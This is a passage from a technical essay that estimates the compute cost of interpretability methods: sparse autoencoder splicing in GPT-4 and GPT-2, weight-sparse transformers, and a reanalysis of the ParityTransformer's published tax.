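| 90% | 1.05 | 3.24 | about 1,600 | 0.06% |

Nearly all the differences that matter are in the top few percent of the older score. The last two rows are the least certain, because few reference curves would include well-proportioned dense models trained with a hundredth or a thousandth of the compute.

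Gao's guess about GPT-2 fits the example rather well. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of 3.139 nats for GPT-2 small on web text, which would count as recovering 91% against the assumed losses. The agreement is only rough, because the comparison mixes a measured loss with assumed ones and ignores differences in text and tokenizer.

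Mean ablation would be a slightly better baseline. Assuming a mean-ablated loss of 7.44 nats, the same splice would recover 96% of the loss instead of 98%. A reader still couldn't tell from 96% that the splice had raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### What the 10% leaves out

The figure has nothing to do with the compute needed to train the autoencoder, which is tiny. Gao and colleagues plot reconstruction error for autoencoders that used between about a billionth and a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They measure this error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation, and fit it with

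0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

where C is the autoencoder's training compute as a share of GPT-4's. At the top of the plotted range the error is still about 0.24. The exponent is so small that halving the part above 0.09 would take nearly 4,000 times the compute. They also found that the loss gap follows the reconstruction error as a power law when the number of active entries stays fixed, so spending more on autoencoders of this kind should shrink the tax, but slowly. They don't fully understand the fitted floor of 0.09. An autoencoder with unlimited entries could reproduce its input perfectly, and their best guess is that part of the activations is close to unstructured noise, which a dictionary learns very inefficiently. OpenAI said that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

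The 10% figure also applies only to one setting of k, the number of active entries. Raising k preserves more of the activation and narrows the gap. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders for the Qwen3 models with targets of 80 and 160 active entries, and the target of 160 generally raised the loss less. A large enough k eliminates the tax, but the autoencoder then no longer simplifies the activation, which was its purpose.

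Context length also affects the measured loss gap. Gao and colleagues ran all their experiments on passages of 64 tokens, which they acknowledge may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behavior. Activations later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because they carry more features, so the gap could be wider on long documents. But in GPT-2 small, splicing hurts the prediction at the first position far more than at other positions, and that position has more weight in a short passage, which tends to widen the gap on short passages. The published results don't show which effect is larger for GPT-4. In either case, the dense reference models have to be evaluated on the same short passages.

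The 10% figure reflects only how much useful information gets through the dictionary, so it doesn't mean that researchers understand 10% of GPT-4. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active entry per token could reconstruct everything and still have no structure worth studying. Many of the real GPT-4 features fire with no clear pattern. To measure this problem in GPT-2 small, they replaced each entry's activation with a prediction from a simple rule made of short token patterns with wildcards. With these simulated activations, the model predicted text better than one that predicts each token only from the one before it, and they claim little more than that. Later papers show more clearly that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee understanding. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on synthetic data with known features, and three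 of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that autoencoders trained on models with random weights often reconstruct about as well, and get similar automatic interpretability scores, as those trained on real models.

### Other layers, and several at once

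A compute share measured at one layer doesn't carry over to the others. In GPT-2 small, Gao et al. found that the damage from a splice grew with every later layer. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, however, He et al. found that splices into the residual stream did little harm in the first two layers, much more in the next few, and gradually less from there to the end. They also found that splicing attention outputs tended to do the most damage, the reverse of the ordering Conmy described in 2024. The two sets of autoencoders differ in training method and underlying model, so neither ordering is a safe default.

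Studying a whole computation means splicing at many layers at once. Multiplying the individual taxes of two splices gives their combined tax only if the second splice raises the reducible loss by the same proportion as the first, and there is no particular reason why it should. Suppose two sites in the assumed model above each have a gap of 0.21 nats when spliced alone, and so a multiplier of about 10. Multiplying gives roughly 100, but if the gaps added up to 0.42 nats, the curve would give 53.

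The gaps may not be additive either. The second autoencoder could discard mostly what the first had already lost, in which case the joint gap would stay near 0.21 nats and the multiplier near 10. But the second autoencoder also receives activations computed from the first one's reconstruction. It wasn't trained on such activations and may handle them badly. If that raised the joint gap to 0.6 nats, the multiplier would be about 170. The only way to find the joint multiplier is to run the model with all the autoencoders in place and convert the resulting loss.

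### How much of the gap comes from the training objective

Gao and colleagues trained their autoencoders to minimize the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. This loss weights every direction in activation space equally, whether or not the later layers use it. Braun and colleagues instead trained autoencoders "end to end". They spliced the autoencoder into a frozen GPT-2 small and penalized the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the spliced and intact models' predictions. A penalty on activity kept the number of active entries low, as it did for their ordinary autoencoders.

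With the same number of active entries, from 50 to 300, the end-to-end autoencoders had less than 45% of the loss gap of the ordinary ones. They also needed fewer active entries for a similar gap: an ordinary autoencoder averaging 69 had a gap of 0.145 nats, and an end-to-end one reached 0.144 with fewer than 28. The end-to-end autoencoders took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but the extra compute doesn't seem to explain the smaller gap, because neither a larger dictionary nor twice the data noticeably improved the ordinary ones.

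The pure end-to-end autoencoder, trained directly on the predictions, produced activations that were much further from the original ones at every later layer, even though the final predictions were similar. The spliced model may therefore compute its predictions differently from GPT-2, so explaining it needn't explain GPT-2. The features also weren't robust to the random seed. Braun and colleagues tried a second version that also penalized differences at the later layers. It had a gap of 0.125 nats with 37 active entries, and its later-layer activations were about as close to the originals as those of the ordinary autoencoder. This version is therefore more convincing evidence that a better objective can reduce the tax without changing the computation under study.

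Very little extra training provides most of the benefit. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), Karvonen trained autoencoders in the ordinary way, then switched to a mixture of KL divergence and squared error for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5 and 10% of a typical run. At each step he rescaled the KL term to match the squared error, so that neither dominated. This cut the loss gap by 20 to 50% on the two models he tried, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. His method generally matched or beat full end-to-end training, except with only 20 active entries, where the short final stage hadn't converged.

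He also left the autoencoder unchanged and trained small corrections elsewhere, such as low-rank adjustments to the language model's own weights. These helped too, but combining them with the fine-tuning brought hardly any further gain. An extremely small adjustment to the autoencoder achieved more than half of the improvement. Karvonen concludes that autoencoders trained on squared error share a common error that is easy to correct. If he is right, part of the gap came from this error rather than from missing features.

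In the assumed model with a gap of 0.21 nats, cutting the gap by 20% would lower the multiplier from 10 to 6.6, and cutting it by 50% would lower the multiplier to 3.5. The 55% reduction that Braun and colleagues found would lower it to about 3. No one has published such a result for GPT-4, and the proportions may well differ in a model that size. But the published tenfold figure comes from an autoencoder trained on squared error alone, so it is better treated as the tax of a particular 2024 training recipe than as a property of GPT-4.

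A smaller tax doesn't guarantee a more useful autoencoder. Karvonen tested his autoencoders on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful their features are in practice. For one of his two designs, fine-tuning made it easier to find single features that match known concepts and to change one attribute of a subject without changing the others. But it made the features less effective for removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. Researchers who want to trace circuits may still benefit from a smaller loss gap, since it leaves less of the model's behaviour in an unexplained error term.

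*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) recounts a dispute over whether reconstruction errors are more harmful than other errors of the same size. Gurnee found that a reconstruction raised the loss more than a random vector at the same distance from the original activation, which suggested that autoencoders make systematic errors that matter for the model's output. Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, found that the effect disappeared with a different kind of random perturbation. The choice of perturbation matters because a purely random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions mostly misses the directions that later layers use, and so does little harm. An autoencoder's errors probably lie more along the directions in which activations vary.

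The case that autoencoder errors are unusually bad is therefore weak, but the size of an error still doesn't determine how much it raises the loss. Gao and colleagues found the same when they compared ways of choosing the active entries. At equal reconstruction error, keeping the k largest gave a lower spliced loss than the alternatives. Estimating a compute tax requires running the spliced model, not just measuring reconstruction error.

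### What later papers report

The compute measure hasn't replaced the older ones. Karvonen reports the loss gap, and He et al. report it along with the fraction of variance explained. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* gives the zero-ablation score and reconstruction error.

The choice of metric determines whether a reader can later convert the result to a share of pretraining compute. To convert a loss gap, the reader needs only the intact model's loss and a dense reference on the same text. Converting loss recovered also requires the zero-ablated loss, because a figure such as 98% gives the gap only if the range between the zero-ablated and intact losses is known. Variance explained can't be converted to a share of compute.

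Even when the gap is known, the Qwen3 autoencoders are harder to convert because He and colleagues spliced them into instruction-tuned models and measured the loss on educational web pages. Instruction tuning changes how well a model predicts ordinary web text, so the intact model may no longer lie on the curve for pretrained models. As with a model trained past the compute optimum, the conversion should use the intact model's equivalent dense compute instead of its actual compute. Otherwise it would attribute the effect of the tuning to the autoencoder.

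Rajamanoharan and colleagues dealt with the 2024 objection in a way that takes almost no work. Conmy said the revised paper would list all the cross-entropy losses so that readers could scale them however they liked. Someone with a suitable series of dense models could work out the compute from those losses, together with the evaluation text, the context length, the site and the number of active entries.

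## Counting the compute of a weight-sparse model

For a spliced autoencoder, the hard part of the conversion is the reference curve. For a weight-sparse model, it is also unclear how much compute the model itself uses. Nearly all its weights are zero, and a count can include or exclude the multiplications by zero. The same model at the same loss can show a several-hundredfold tax if they are included and a saving if they are excluded.

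### How the zeros get there

For their 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues start with a fairly ordinary model in the style of GPT-2, usually with 8 layers, a width of 2,048 and a context of 256 tokens. They train it on Python code that they generated with two OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens of this code are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to real code. Each training step has three parts:

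1. Compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight, for every weight in the model, including those now at zero.
2. Let AdamW, a standard optimizer, turn the gradients into adjustments and apply them to every weight.
3. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. The same fraction survives in every matrix, and each neuron keeps at least four connections so that fewer neurons go dead.

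The fraction of weights kept nonzero starts at 100% and falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. This reduction is called annealing. A weight zeroed at one step can become nonzero again at the next if its adjustment is large enough, so the pattern of connections can keep changing.

Because the limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, the researchers can widen a model while holding that number fixed. In Gao and colleagues' main scaling plot, the models have between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights and total sizes from about 10 million to about 1 billion.

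One component stays dense: a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary, which adjusts each prediction according to the most recent token. The table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the 0.9 million nonzero weights of the sparsest models, but each prediction only requires looking up one row. Parameter counts are therefore an unreliable guide to compute, however the zeros are counted.

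### The published range

Gao and colleagues write that sparse models need "vastly (100-1000x) more training and inference compute than dense models of comparable capability". This claim appears once in their preprint, in the limitations section. They don't define compute or give a reference curve. They compare the circuits of a sparse and a dense model with the same loss, but don't state how much compute either model took. In an appendix, they explain why the sparse models run slowly on current hardware, but they don't derive the range there either. The abstract of the 2026 ICML version has no compute figure.

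The range is therefore an estimate by people who know the models well, and an outsider can't reproduce it. Checking it would require a series of dense models trained on the same generated code. We can still work out what kind of compute the range must refer to.

### One layer, three counts

There are three reasonable ways to count:

- The nonzero count includes only operations on nonzero weights, as if hardware could skip every zero for free.
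- The executed count includes every operation the machine performs, with the zeros.
- Hardware time is the number of seconds on a particular device.

Suppose each layer of a sparse model has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and 1,000 of its million weights are nonzero. Suppose also that the model reaches the same loss, after the same number of training tokens, as a dense model whose layers have 60 inputs and 60 outputs, and so 3,600 weights each. The figure of 3,600 is extrapolated from a scaling law for sparse models, explained below. Since the losses are equal, the multiplier is the sparse model's compute divided by the dense model's.

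Running a token through a layer takes 2 FLOP per weight, and training on it takes 6. For hardware time, Gao and colleagues cite figures for Nvidia's H100 chip from a blog post by Hazy Research, a Stanford group. The chip's tensor cores, which only multiply matrices, reach about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip reaches about 60 trillion. The dense layer takes 7,200 FLOP per token to run and 21,600 to train, which take 0.0073 and 0.022 nanoseconds at the tensor cores' peak speed.

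| Count | Running the sparse layer, per token | Inference multiplier | Training it, per token | Training multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights only | 2,000 FLOP | 0.28 | 6,000 FLOP | 0.28 |
| As executed, zeros included | 2 million FLOP | 280 | 6 million FLOP | 280 |
| H100 time, dense routines | 2.0 ns | 280 | 6.1 ns | 280 |
| H100 time, zeros skipped where possible | 0.033 ns | 4.6 | 2.1 ns | 96 |

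The first two rows are for the same model with the same loss, but their figures differ by a factor of 1,000, the ratio of all weights to nonzero weights. The training figures are for a layer that has already reached its final sparsity.

The published range of 100 to 1,000 almost certainly includes the zeros, either as executed operations or as time. If it counted only nonzero weights, a sparse model would need at least 100 times as many nonzero weights as the dense model has weights in total. Experiments at lower sparsity find the reverse, that a nonzero weight picked from a large matrix is worth more than a dense weight. If the zeros are included and 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a tax of 100 to 1,000 means that each nonzero weight is worth between 1 and 10 dense ones, which is quite believable.

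Zero weights alone don't explain the tax well for the less sparse models. A model with 14.8 million nonzero weights out of a billion has about 68 weights for every nonzero one, so the zeros can't produce a tax of 100 unless a nonzero weight is worth less than a weight in a dense model. Either the range describes only the sparsest models or it includes other sources of slowness.

### Why scattered zeros are slow

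Tensor cores are fast because they work on regular blocks of data. The chip copies a contiguous tile of the weight matrix from main memory into fast on-chip memory, and the tensor cores multiply the whole tile at once, in operations of up to 128 by 256. If 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero and scattered at random, a tile of that size, with 32,768 entries, would contain about 33 nonzero weights, so there would be almost no empty tiles for the chip to skip.

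The chip's general-purpose units, called CUDA cores, can fetch weights one at a time, but their peak speed is about 16 times lower. Based on peak speeds alone, skipping zeros on these cores would be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that the CUDA cores were faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered values is slow. Their sparsest models are well below that threshold, but the 4.6 in the table is still a best case.

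They also tried 2:4 sparsity, a compromise that Nvidia builds into its tensor cores. If at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero, the hardware can skip half the multiplications and run up to twice as fast. The improvement was generally less than twofold and came mostly when between 1% and 50% of the weights were nonzero. Even a twofold speedup is a small gain for a matrix in which 999 of every 1,000 entries are zero.

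Choosing which entries to keep also takes significant time, because the standard routine sorts them. Gao and colleagues sped this up a lot by searching for the right cutoff value instead. But their training setup wasn't suited to the faster sparse routines, and they didn't adapt it because that would have slowed their experiments.

### What better software could remove

A routine that skips zeros helps inference much more than training, because inference only runs the model forward. In the example, moving the forward pass to the CUDA cores lowers the inference multiplier from 280 to about 5 at peak speed.

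Training also requires two backward computations. The first passes the error signal back through the layer by multiplying it by the same sparse weights, so it can also skip the zeros. The second multiplies the layer's inputs by the error signals to get the weight gradient, which gives an adjustment for every weight. Both of those matrices are dense. Only 1,000 of the million results matter, but the simple method has to compute them all, because which ones matter depends on each weight's size after its adjustment. A third of the training operations therefore remain dense, so skipping zeros in the rest saves at most a factor of three, and the training multiplier in the last row is still 96.

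Gao and colleagues think it may be possible to approximate the selection or spread it over many steps. AdamW poses a related problem because it stores two running averages for every weight. When Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important of these averages, training got noticeably worse.

Annealing also adds to the training compute. If the nonzero fraction falls linearly from 100% to 0.1% over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. A routine that skipped every zero, including in the weight gradient, would still perform about 250 times as many operations per token on average as the finished sparse model needs. This raises the nonzero count for training in the example from 0.28 to about 70. In H100 time, the multiplier would fall only from 280 to about 190, because the first half of the run would have to use dense routines almost throughout.

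The compute used for annealing may be avoidable. Gao and colleagues report that a long annealing period currently helps optimization substantially but would take a massive amount of compute at larger scale. They also reached a similar final loss with schedules that drop to the final sparsity within the first few steps.

They regard wiring as the fundamental limit. To use scattered weights efficiently, a chip has to route each one from memory to its own arithmetic circuit, and those routes take up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic circuits. Even a chip designed for sparse models would therefore perform fewer operations per unit of area than a dense chip. They conclude that sparse models can't catch up with dense ones "in terms of kernel efficiency", where a kernel is a routine that runs on the chip.

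That argument is convincing about the time each operation takes, but the total also depends on how many operations the sparse model needs. In the example, each operation on the H100 is 16 times slower but the model needs only 0.28 times as many, which gives the 4.6. A chip that brought the slowdown per operation below 3.6 times would make the sparse model faster to run than the dense one. Gao and colleagues are more pessimistic in their discussion and call it unlikely that these networks will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

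Some of the tax comes from the training method rather than the hardware. Their method leaves many neurons dead, and they believe it explores possible patterns of connections inefficiently. Fixing either problem would lower the loss for the same compute and reduce the tax under all three counts.

### When sparsity saves compute

Other researchers prune models for efficiency, and some find no tax. In Frantar and colleagues' scaling law, a sparse model matches a dense model with more weights than the sparse model has nonzero weights. They trained each sparse model with all its weights for the first quarter of the run, pruned it gradually over the middle half, and kept it at its final sparsity for the last quarter.

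At 75% sparsity, the model starts out four times its final size. Counting only nonzero weights, training takes 2.125 times the compute of a dense model of the final size: 1 for the first quarter, 0.875 for the middle half and 0.25 for the last quarter. But it reaches the loss of a dense model 2.16 times that size, so the two come out almost even. The same calculation at each of their sparsity levels, for language models and against dense models trained on the same number of tokens, gives these multipliers:

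| Share of zeros | Dense weights matched per nonzero weight | Training, nonzero count | Inference, nonzero count | Both, executed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 1.4 | 0.38 | 3.0 |

In every row, inference is a saving under the nonzero count and a tax under the executed count. Training switches from a saving to a tax somewhere above 75% sparsity, even under the nonzero count, because the large dense model at the start takes up a growing share of the compute.

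Frantar and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they looked for the best sparsity at a fixed number of nonzero weights and a fixed training budget. For language models, the training length at which 50% sparsity becomes the best choice depends on whether the zeros use compute. It is less than three times the compute-optimal length for a dense model if they don't, and about 70 times that length if they do.

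Sparsity can save time on existing hardware. With the 2:4 pattern, they found that a sparse language model matches a dense one with 1.56 times as many weights as the sparse model has nonzero weights. If the chip delivered the full doubling of speed, the sparse model would take about 0.64 times as long to run as the dense one. Allowing only one nonzero weight in four raised the ratio only to 1.62. At 75% sparsity, requiring a regular pattern seems to lose most of the gain from freely chosen connections.

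The result also depends on whether the dense starting model's training is counted. Frantar and colleagues pruned already-trained vision models, using additional training equal to 5.6% of the original. To match the 50% and 75% sparse versions, training a sparse model from scratch would have taken four to five times as much data as the pruning alone, but only about a quarter as much as the original training and pruning combined.

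*The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. The paper compares pruning schedules on language models that started with 58 to 468 million parameters and ended with 20 to 80% of their prunable weights at zero. The best general schedule used a quarter of the compute for dense training, half for pruning and a quarter for recovery. It then fits the standard formula for loss in terms of parameters and tokens, but replaces the parameter count with its average over the run.

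One formula then described sparse and dense models alike, with an average error of 0.016 nats. Compute is proportional to average parameters times tokens, so by this count a sparse and a dense model with the same training compute and tokens end at the same loss, and the training multiplier is 1. The match is good but not exact. The average error reached 0.03 nats at 60% sparsity, which on a typical curve for web text at a loss near 2.7 is worth about 20% of the compute. A larger test, with a model that started at 1.14 billion parameters and lost half of them, ended at 2.44 against 2.46 for the dense model. (Jin and colleagues label these values perplexities, but they look like losses in nats.)

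At 80% sparsity, the average parameter count over training is about 40% of the starting size and twice the final nonzero count. The finished model therefore has half as many nonzero parameters as the dense model it matches, which gives an inference multiplier of 0.5. But Jin and colleagues lacked hardware and software that could use scattered sparsity, so they multiplied by the zeros instead of skipping them. They say the true compute could be up to five times their "effective compute". Over the whole run at 80% sparsity, it was about 2.5 times, because the machine processed the full starting size throughout and the average was 40% of it. If we count the multiplications by zero, the multiplier is therefore 2.5 for both training and inference, instead of 1 for training and 0.5 for inference.

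Their largest projected saving also becomes an increase when the zeros are counted. For a model that will process 100 trillion tokens in use, they estimate that the best dense model needs 8.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP over its lifetime and an 80% sparse model needs 5.58 × 10²⁴, a saving of 31%. The sparse model has 14 billion nonzero weights in matrices with 70 billion entries. If the hardware also multiplies by the zeros, the sparse model's lifetime total rises to about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.6 times the dense model's.

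### From 80% zeros to 99.9%

These savings are compatible with a tax of 100 or more. In the law of Frantar and colleagues, the value of a nonzero weight levels off as sparsity rises. When the law is extended to 99.9% zeros, their constants for language models make each nonzero weight worth 3.6 dense weights, the figure behind the example layer, and limit that value to 3.65 at any sparsity. Going from 75% to 99.9% zeros multiplies the executed operations per nonzero weight by 250, from 4 to 1,000, but multiplies the weight's value by only 1.7. The multiplier based on executed operations therefore rises from 1.9 to 280.

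That extrapolation goes far beyond the data of Frantar and colleagues. At very high sparsity, such as 1 nonzero weight in 64, they sometimes saw slightly worse results than the law predicts, so the true value at 1 in 1,000 may be below 3.6 and the tax above 280. Still, 280 lies in the middle of the published range, and computing with the zero weights, combined with the levelling-off they had already measured, is enough to produce it.

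The average-parameter rule can't be extended in the same way to the models of Gao and colleagues, who find that making the weights sparser at a fixed total size raises the loss. Under their long annealing, a model with a billion weights averages about 250 million nonzero ones over training whether it ends with 1% or 0.1% nonzero. The rule would therefore predict almost the same loss in both cases, equal to that of a dense model with 250 million parameters. It seems to need a schedule that leaves the model enough training after pruning, as Jin and colleagues' does. With their schedule at 99.9% sparsity, nearly all the steps would take place close to the final sparsity, and the average would be only about 4 times the final count, close to the 3.6 from the other law.

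The groups stop at different sparsities because they have different goals. Frantar and colleagues want efficiency and regard about 75% sparsity as the best level, after which the gains diminish quickly. Gao and colleagues want an interpretable model in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections, so they continue far past the level where zeroing more weights improves the loss. They also make other choices that slow the model down, such as using unusually small attention heads.

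Gao and colleagues' method of choosing connections also slows training, because it lets removed weights return and therefore requires the dense weight gradient. Letting weights return gives the model more chances to find good connections. Jin and colleagues remove weights permanently, so in principle they only need gradients for the remaining weights.

### Training and inference need separate multipliers

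The published range covers training and inference together, but the two multipliers need not be equal. They are equal in the executed count above only because the dense and sparse models train on the same number of tokens. With a different dense reference, one multiplier rises and the other falls.

Suppose the sparse model has a million nonzero weights out of a billion and trains on all 35 billion tokens of the Python data. The matching dense model, with 3.6 million weights, would see nearly 10,000 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 for compute-optimal training. According to the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, a dense model about 5 times larger could reach the same loss with about 14 times less training compute. Against that model, the training multiplier rises from 280 to about 3,900, and the inference multiplier falls to about 55. The refit describes web text with far fewer tokens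 per weight, so these numbers show only the direction and rough size of the effect. Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens lowered the sparse model's loss but generally made its circuits larger, so longer training isn't a simple solution.

Which multiplier matters depends on what the sparse model is for. Gao and colleagues mainly hope to train and fully interpret a model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. Such a model would exist mainly for study, so its training compute would matter most. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of 6, so a multiplier of 100 to 1,000, if it held at that size, would imply 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a sparse equivalent. For a sparse model in everyday use, the inference multiplier would matter more, and better software could reduce that multiplier the most.

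A different response is to keep the dense model and look for sparse structure inside it. Gao and colleagues made a start by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations at every layer. Users could then keep running the dense model, and the only added compute would be for training the sparse model and for any analysis researchers did with it. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the substantial extra computation needed to train sparse models, or to learn separate sparse representations, as a reason to extract circuits from dense models by other means.

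## Checking a published tax: the ParityTransformer

An outsider can recompute most of the figure for the ParityTransformer, but not the figures for GPT-4 or weight-sparse transformers. Mack and colleagues list the losses, training tokens and processing speeds behind their estimate of 8 to 14 times for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the trained models are public. The lower end of the estimate holds up fairly well, partly because two errors in it cancel. The upper end depends on measurements from a much smaller model.

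### A dictionary computed from feature numbers

An autoencoder stores a direction for every dictionary entry, so placing one with 32,768 entries before every MLP of a 1.3-billion-parameter model would raise the total to 4.5 billion parameters. A three-level design has a larger dictionary and would raise the total to 14.2 billion. Mack and colleagues ran out of GPU memory when they tried that design, though they kept a full copy of the model on each GPU and didn't try splitting it.

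The ParityTransformer stores no dictionary. It numbers its features and works out each direction from the number when it needs it:

1. Write the feature's number as a string of binary digits, 22 of them for a model of width 2,048.
2. For each of the 2,048 coordinates, compare that string with a fixed string of the same length and count the places where both have a 1.
3. Make the coordinate positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. All coordinates have the same size.

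The name comes from parity, which is whether a count is even or odd. The fixed strings come from the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantees that any two directions are nearly perpendicular. At width 2,048, the cosine of the angle between them is at most about 0.04. A few features have simpler directions, each along one coordinate.

Those simpler features form the first of two levels and let the model avoid scoring the whole dictionary on every token. The bottleneck keeps the 16 strongest. Each of these gives it 256 candidates from the second level's 32,768 features, so it scores at most 4,096 and keeps 32. The MLP then receives a vector rebuilt from the 48 kept features. A three-level version adds 131,072 features and keeps another 64.

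Attention still takes the full residual stream as input. In early experiments, Mack and colleagues got a similar loss with the bottleneck before attention, but the features were harder to interpret. The tax therefore comes from making the inputs to the MLPs sparse, while the rest of the model stays dense.

### Where 8 to 14 comes from

Mack and colleagues report the tax as two factors. The first is the number of training tokens a ParityTransformer needs, relative to a dense model of the same size and about the same loss. The second is the training time per token, relative to the same dense architecture on the same four Nvidia H200 chips. Separating them is the best feature of their accounting, because better software could reduce the second factor without changing the first. The last row of the table gives their product.

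| | Large, two levels | Small, two levels | Small, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.31 billion | 203 million | 203 million |
| ParityTransformer tokens | 20 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Dense tokens | 3.0 billion | 2.13 billion | 2.13 billion |
| Token ratio | 6.7 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Time ratio per token | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.06 |
| Product | 8.1 | 13.8 | 19.4 |

The lower end of the published range comes from the large two-level model. The upper end, 14, could have come from either of two calculations. Multiplying the large model's token ratio by the highest time ratio, 2.06, gives 13.7, and multiplying the two factors for the small two-level model gives 13.8. Both calculations use a measurement from a model with about 200 million parameters. The range leaves out the 19.4 for the small three-level model.

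The only other time ratio at 1.3 billion parameters is 1.55, for a three-level design. Multiplying it by the same token ratio of 6.7 would give about 10, but the paper has no 20-billion-token run of that design, so its token ratio is unknown.

The appendix on experiment costs doesn't give a better figure. It lists $1,536 for the four ParityTransformers and under $300 for all the dense baselines, but that ratio of at least 5 combines models of different sizes. The hours are also hard to reconcile with the measured speeds. The appendix lists about 160 hours on Nvidia's B200 for the large model, while the speed in the table implies 106 hours on the older H200.

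### Four dense runs, four token ratios

The number of dense tokens depends heavily on whether the dense model's learning rate has fallen by the time it reaches the target loss.

The public models show how large this effect is. They are on Hugging Face under the account markhenry, with model cards that document the runs, and their sizes and losses match those in the paper. According to its card, the dense model *vanilla-large-20B* has 1.31 billion parameters and was trained with the same settings as the large ParityTransformer, apart from the bottleneck. It reached the ParityTransformer's loss after 5.42 billion tokens, which makes the token ratio only 3.7. But its learning rate was still at its peak then, and would start falling only after 10 billion tokens. An earlier dense run, *vanilla-24L2048-parity-cold*, began lowering the learning rate as soon as the loss came near the target. It matched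 an earlier ParityTransformer after 3.8 billion tokens.

Two more dense runs are in the paper. The table compares all four with a ParityTransformer trained on 20 billion tokens.

| How the dense run ended | Dense tokens | Dense loss | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for 26 billion tokens, stopped at peak learning rate | 6.82 billion | within 1% of 2.808 | 2.9 |
| Planned for 20 billion, read off at peak learning rate | 5.42 billion | 2.796 | 3.7 |
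| Learning rate lowered on nearing the target | 3.8 billion | 2.793 | 5.3 |
| Planned for 3.0 billion, schedule completed | 3.0 billion | 2.828 | 6.7 |

The ParityTransformer completed its own schedule, so the first two rows favour it unfairly. Mack and colleagues used the last row for their estimate, and explain that they chose the budget of 3.0 billion so that the dense model would finish its schedule at about the target loss. This was the right choice, and it more than doubled the tax they reported.

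They didn't do the same for the small model. They planned to train its dense baseline on 10 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling over the last 40%, but stopped after 2.13 billion, before the learning rate began to fall. The 9.4 is therefore too low. If a completed schedule saved a third of the tokens, roughly as it does at 1.3 billion parameters, the ratio would be about 14. The real increase may be smaller, because this run had a lower peak learning rate and so probably less to gain from reducing it. The 9.4 and the 6.7 come from different kinds of baseline, so the difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of size.

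### What a 1% difference in loss is worth

The dense models match the ParityTransformers' loss to within 1%, which is 0.028 nats at a loss of 2.808. The public runs give two estimates of how many more tokens it takes to lower the loss by that much. In *vanilla-large-20B*, the loss fell from 2.798 to 2.776 as the run went from 5.35 to 5.98 billion tokens. At that rate, a drop of 0.028 nats takes about 15% more tokens. The last two rows of the table give about 21%, although those runs may differ in more than length. With a tolerance of 1% either way, a token ratio of 6.7 could therefore correspond to a ratio at equal loss of anywhere between about 5.5 and 8.

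The actual mismatch makes the large model's tax look too big. The dense model stopped at 2.828 nats, 0.020 above the ParityTransformer. By the same two estimates, it would have needed 3.3 to 3.4 billion tokens to reach the ParityTransformer's loss. That lowers the token ratio to about 5.9 and the product to 7.2.

The gap is probably a little wider than that. The losses in the paper come from short evaluations during training, on a few million tokens, and successive evaluations of the large dense run differed by 0.005 to 0.017 nats. For two of the cards, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored the saved models again on the same 25 million held-out tokens. On this test, the large ParityTransformer has a loss of 2.796 instead of 2.808. If the dense model's loss stays near 2.828, matching the two would take 3.5 to 3.7 billion tokens, which gives a token ratio of about 5.5 and a product of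 6.7. The dense run that needed 3.8 billion tokens gives a similar answer. Correcting for the loss mismatch therefore reduces the 8.1 to about 7.

However, Mack and colleagues ran most of their interpretability tests at 1.3 billion parameters on a variant of this model trained with two additional penalties. The variant predicts worse, with a loss of 2.831 on the longer test, which is almost the same as the dense model's 2.828. So the 8.1 needs no correction for loss if it describes this variant.

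The small models have the opposite problem. The paper compares the two-level ParityTransformer's loss of 3.158 with a dense loss of 3.135, but according to an appendix, the dense run stopped on reaching the loss of the *three-level* model, 3.133. The dense model's loss is therefore 0.023 nats lower than the two-level model's. That difference corresponds to about 13% of the tokens, based on how fast the loss falls at this point in *vanilla-small-20B*, the card for a dense model of the same size. Correcting for it raises the two-level token ratio from 9.4 to 10.6 and the product from 13.8 to nearly 16.

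### A dense model with too little data

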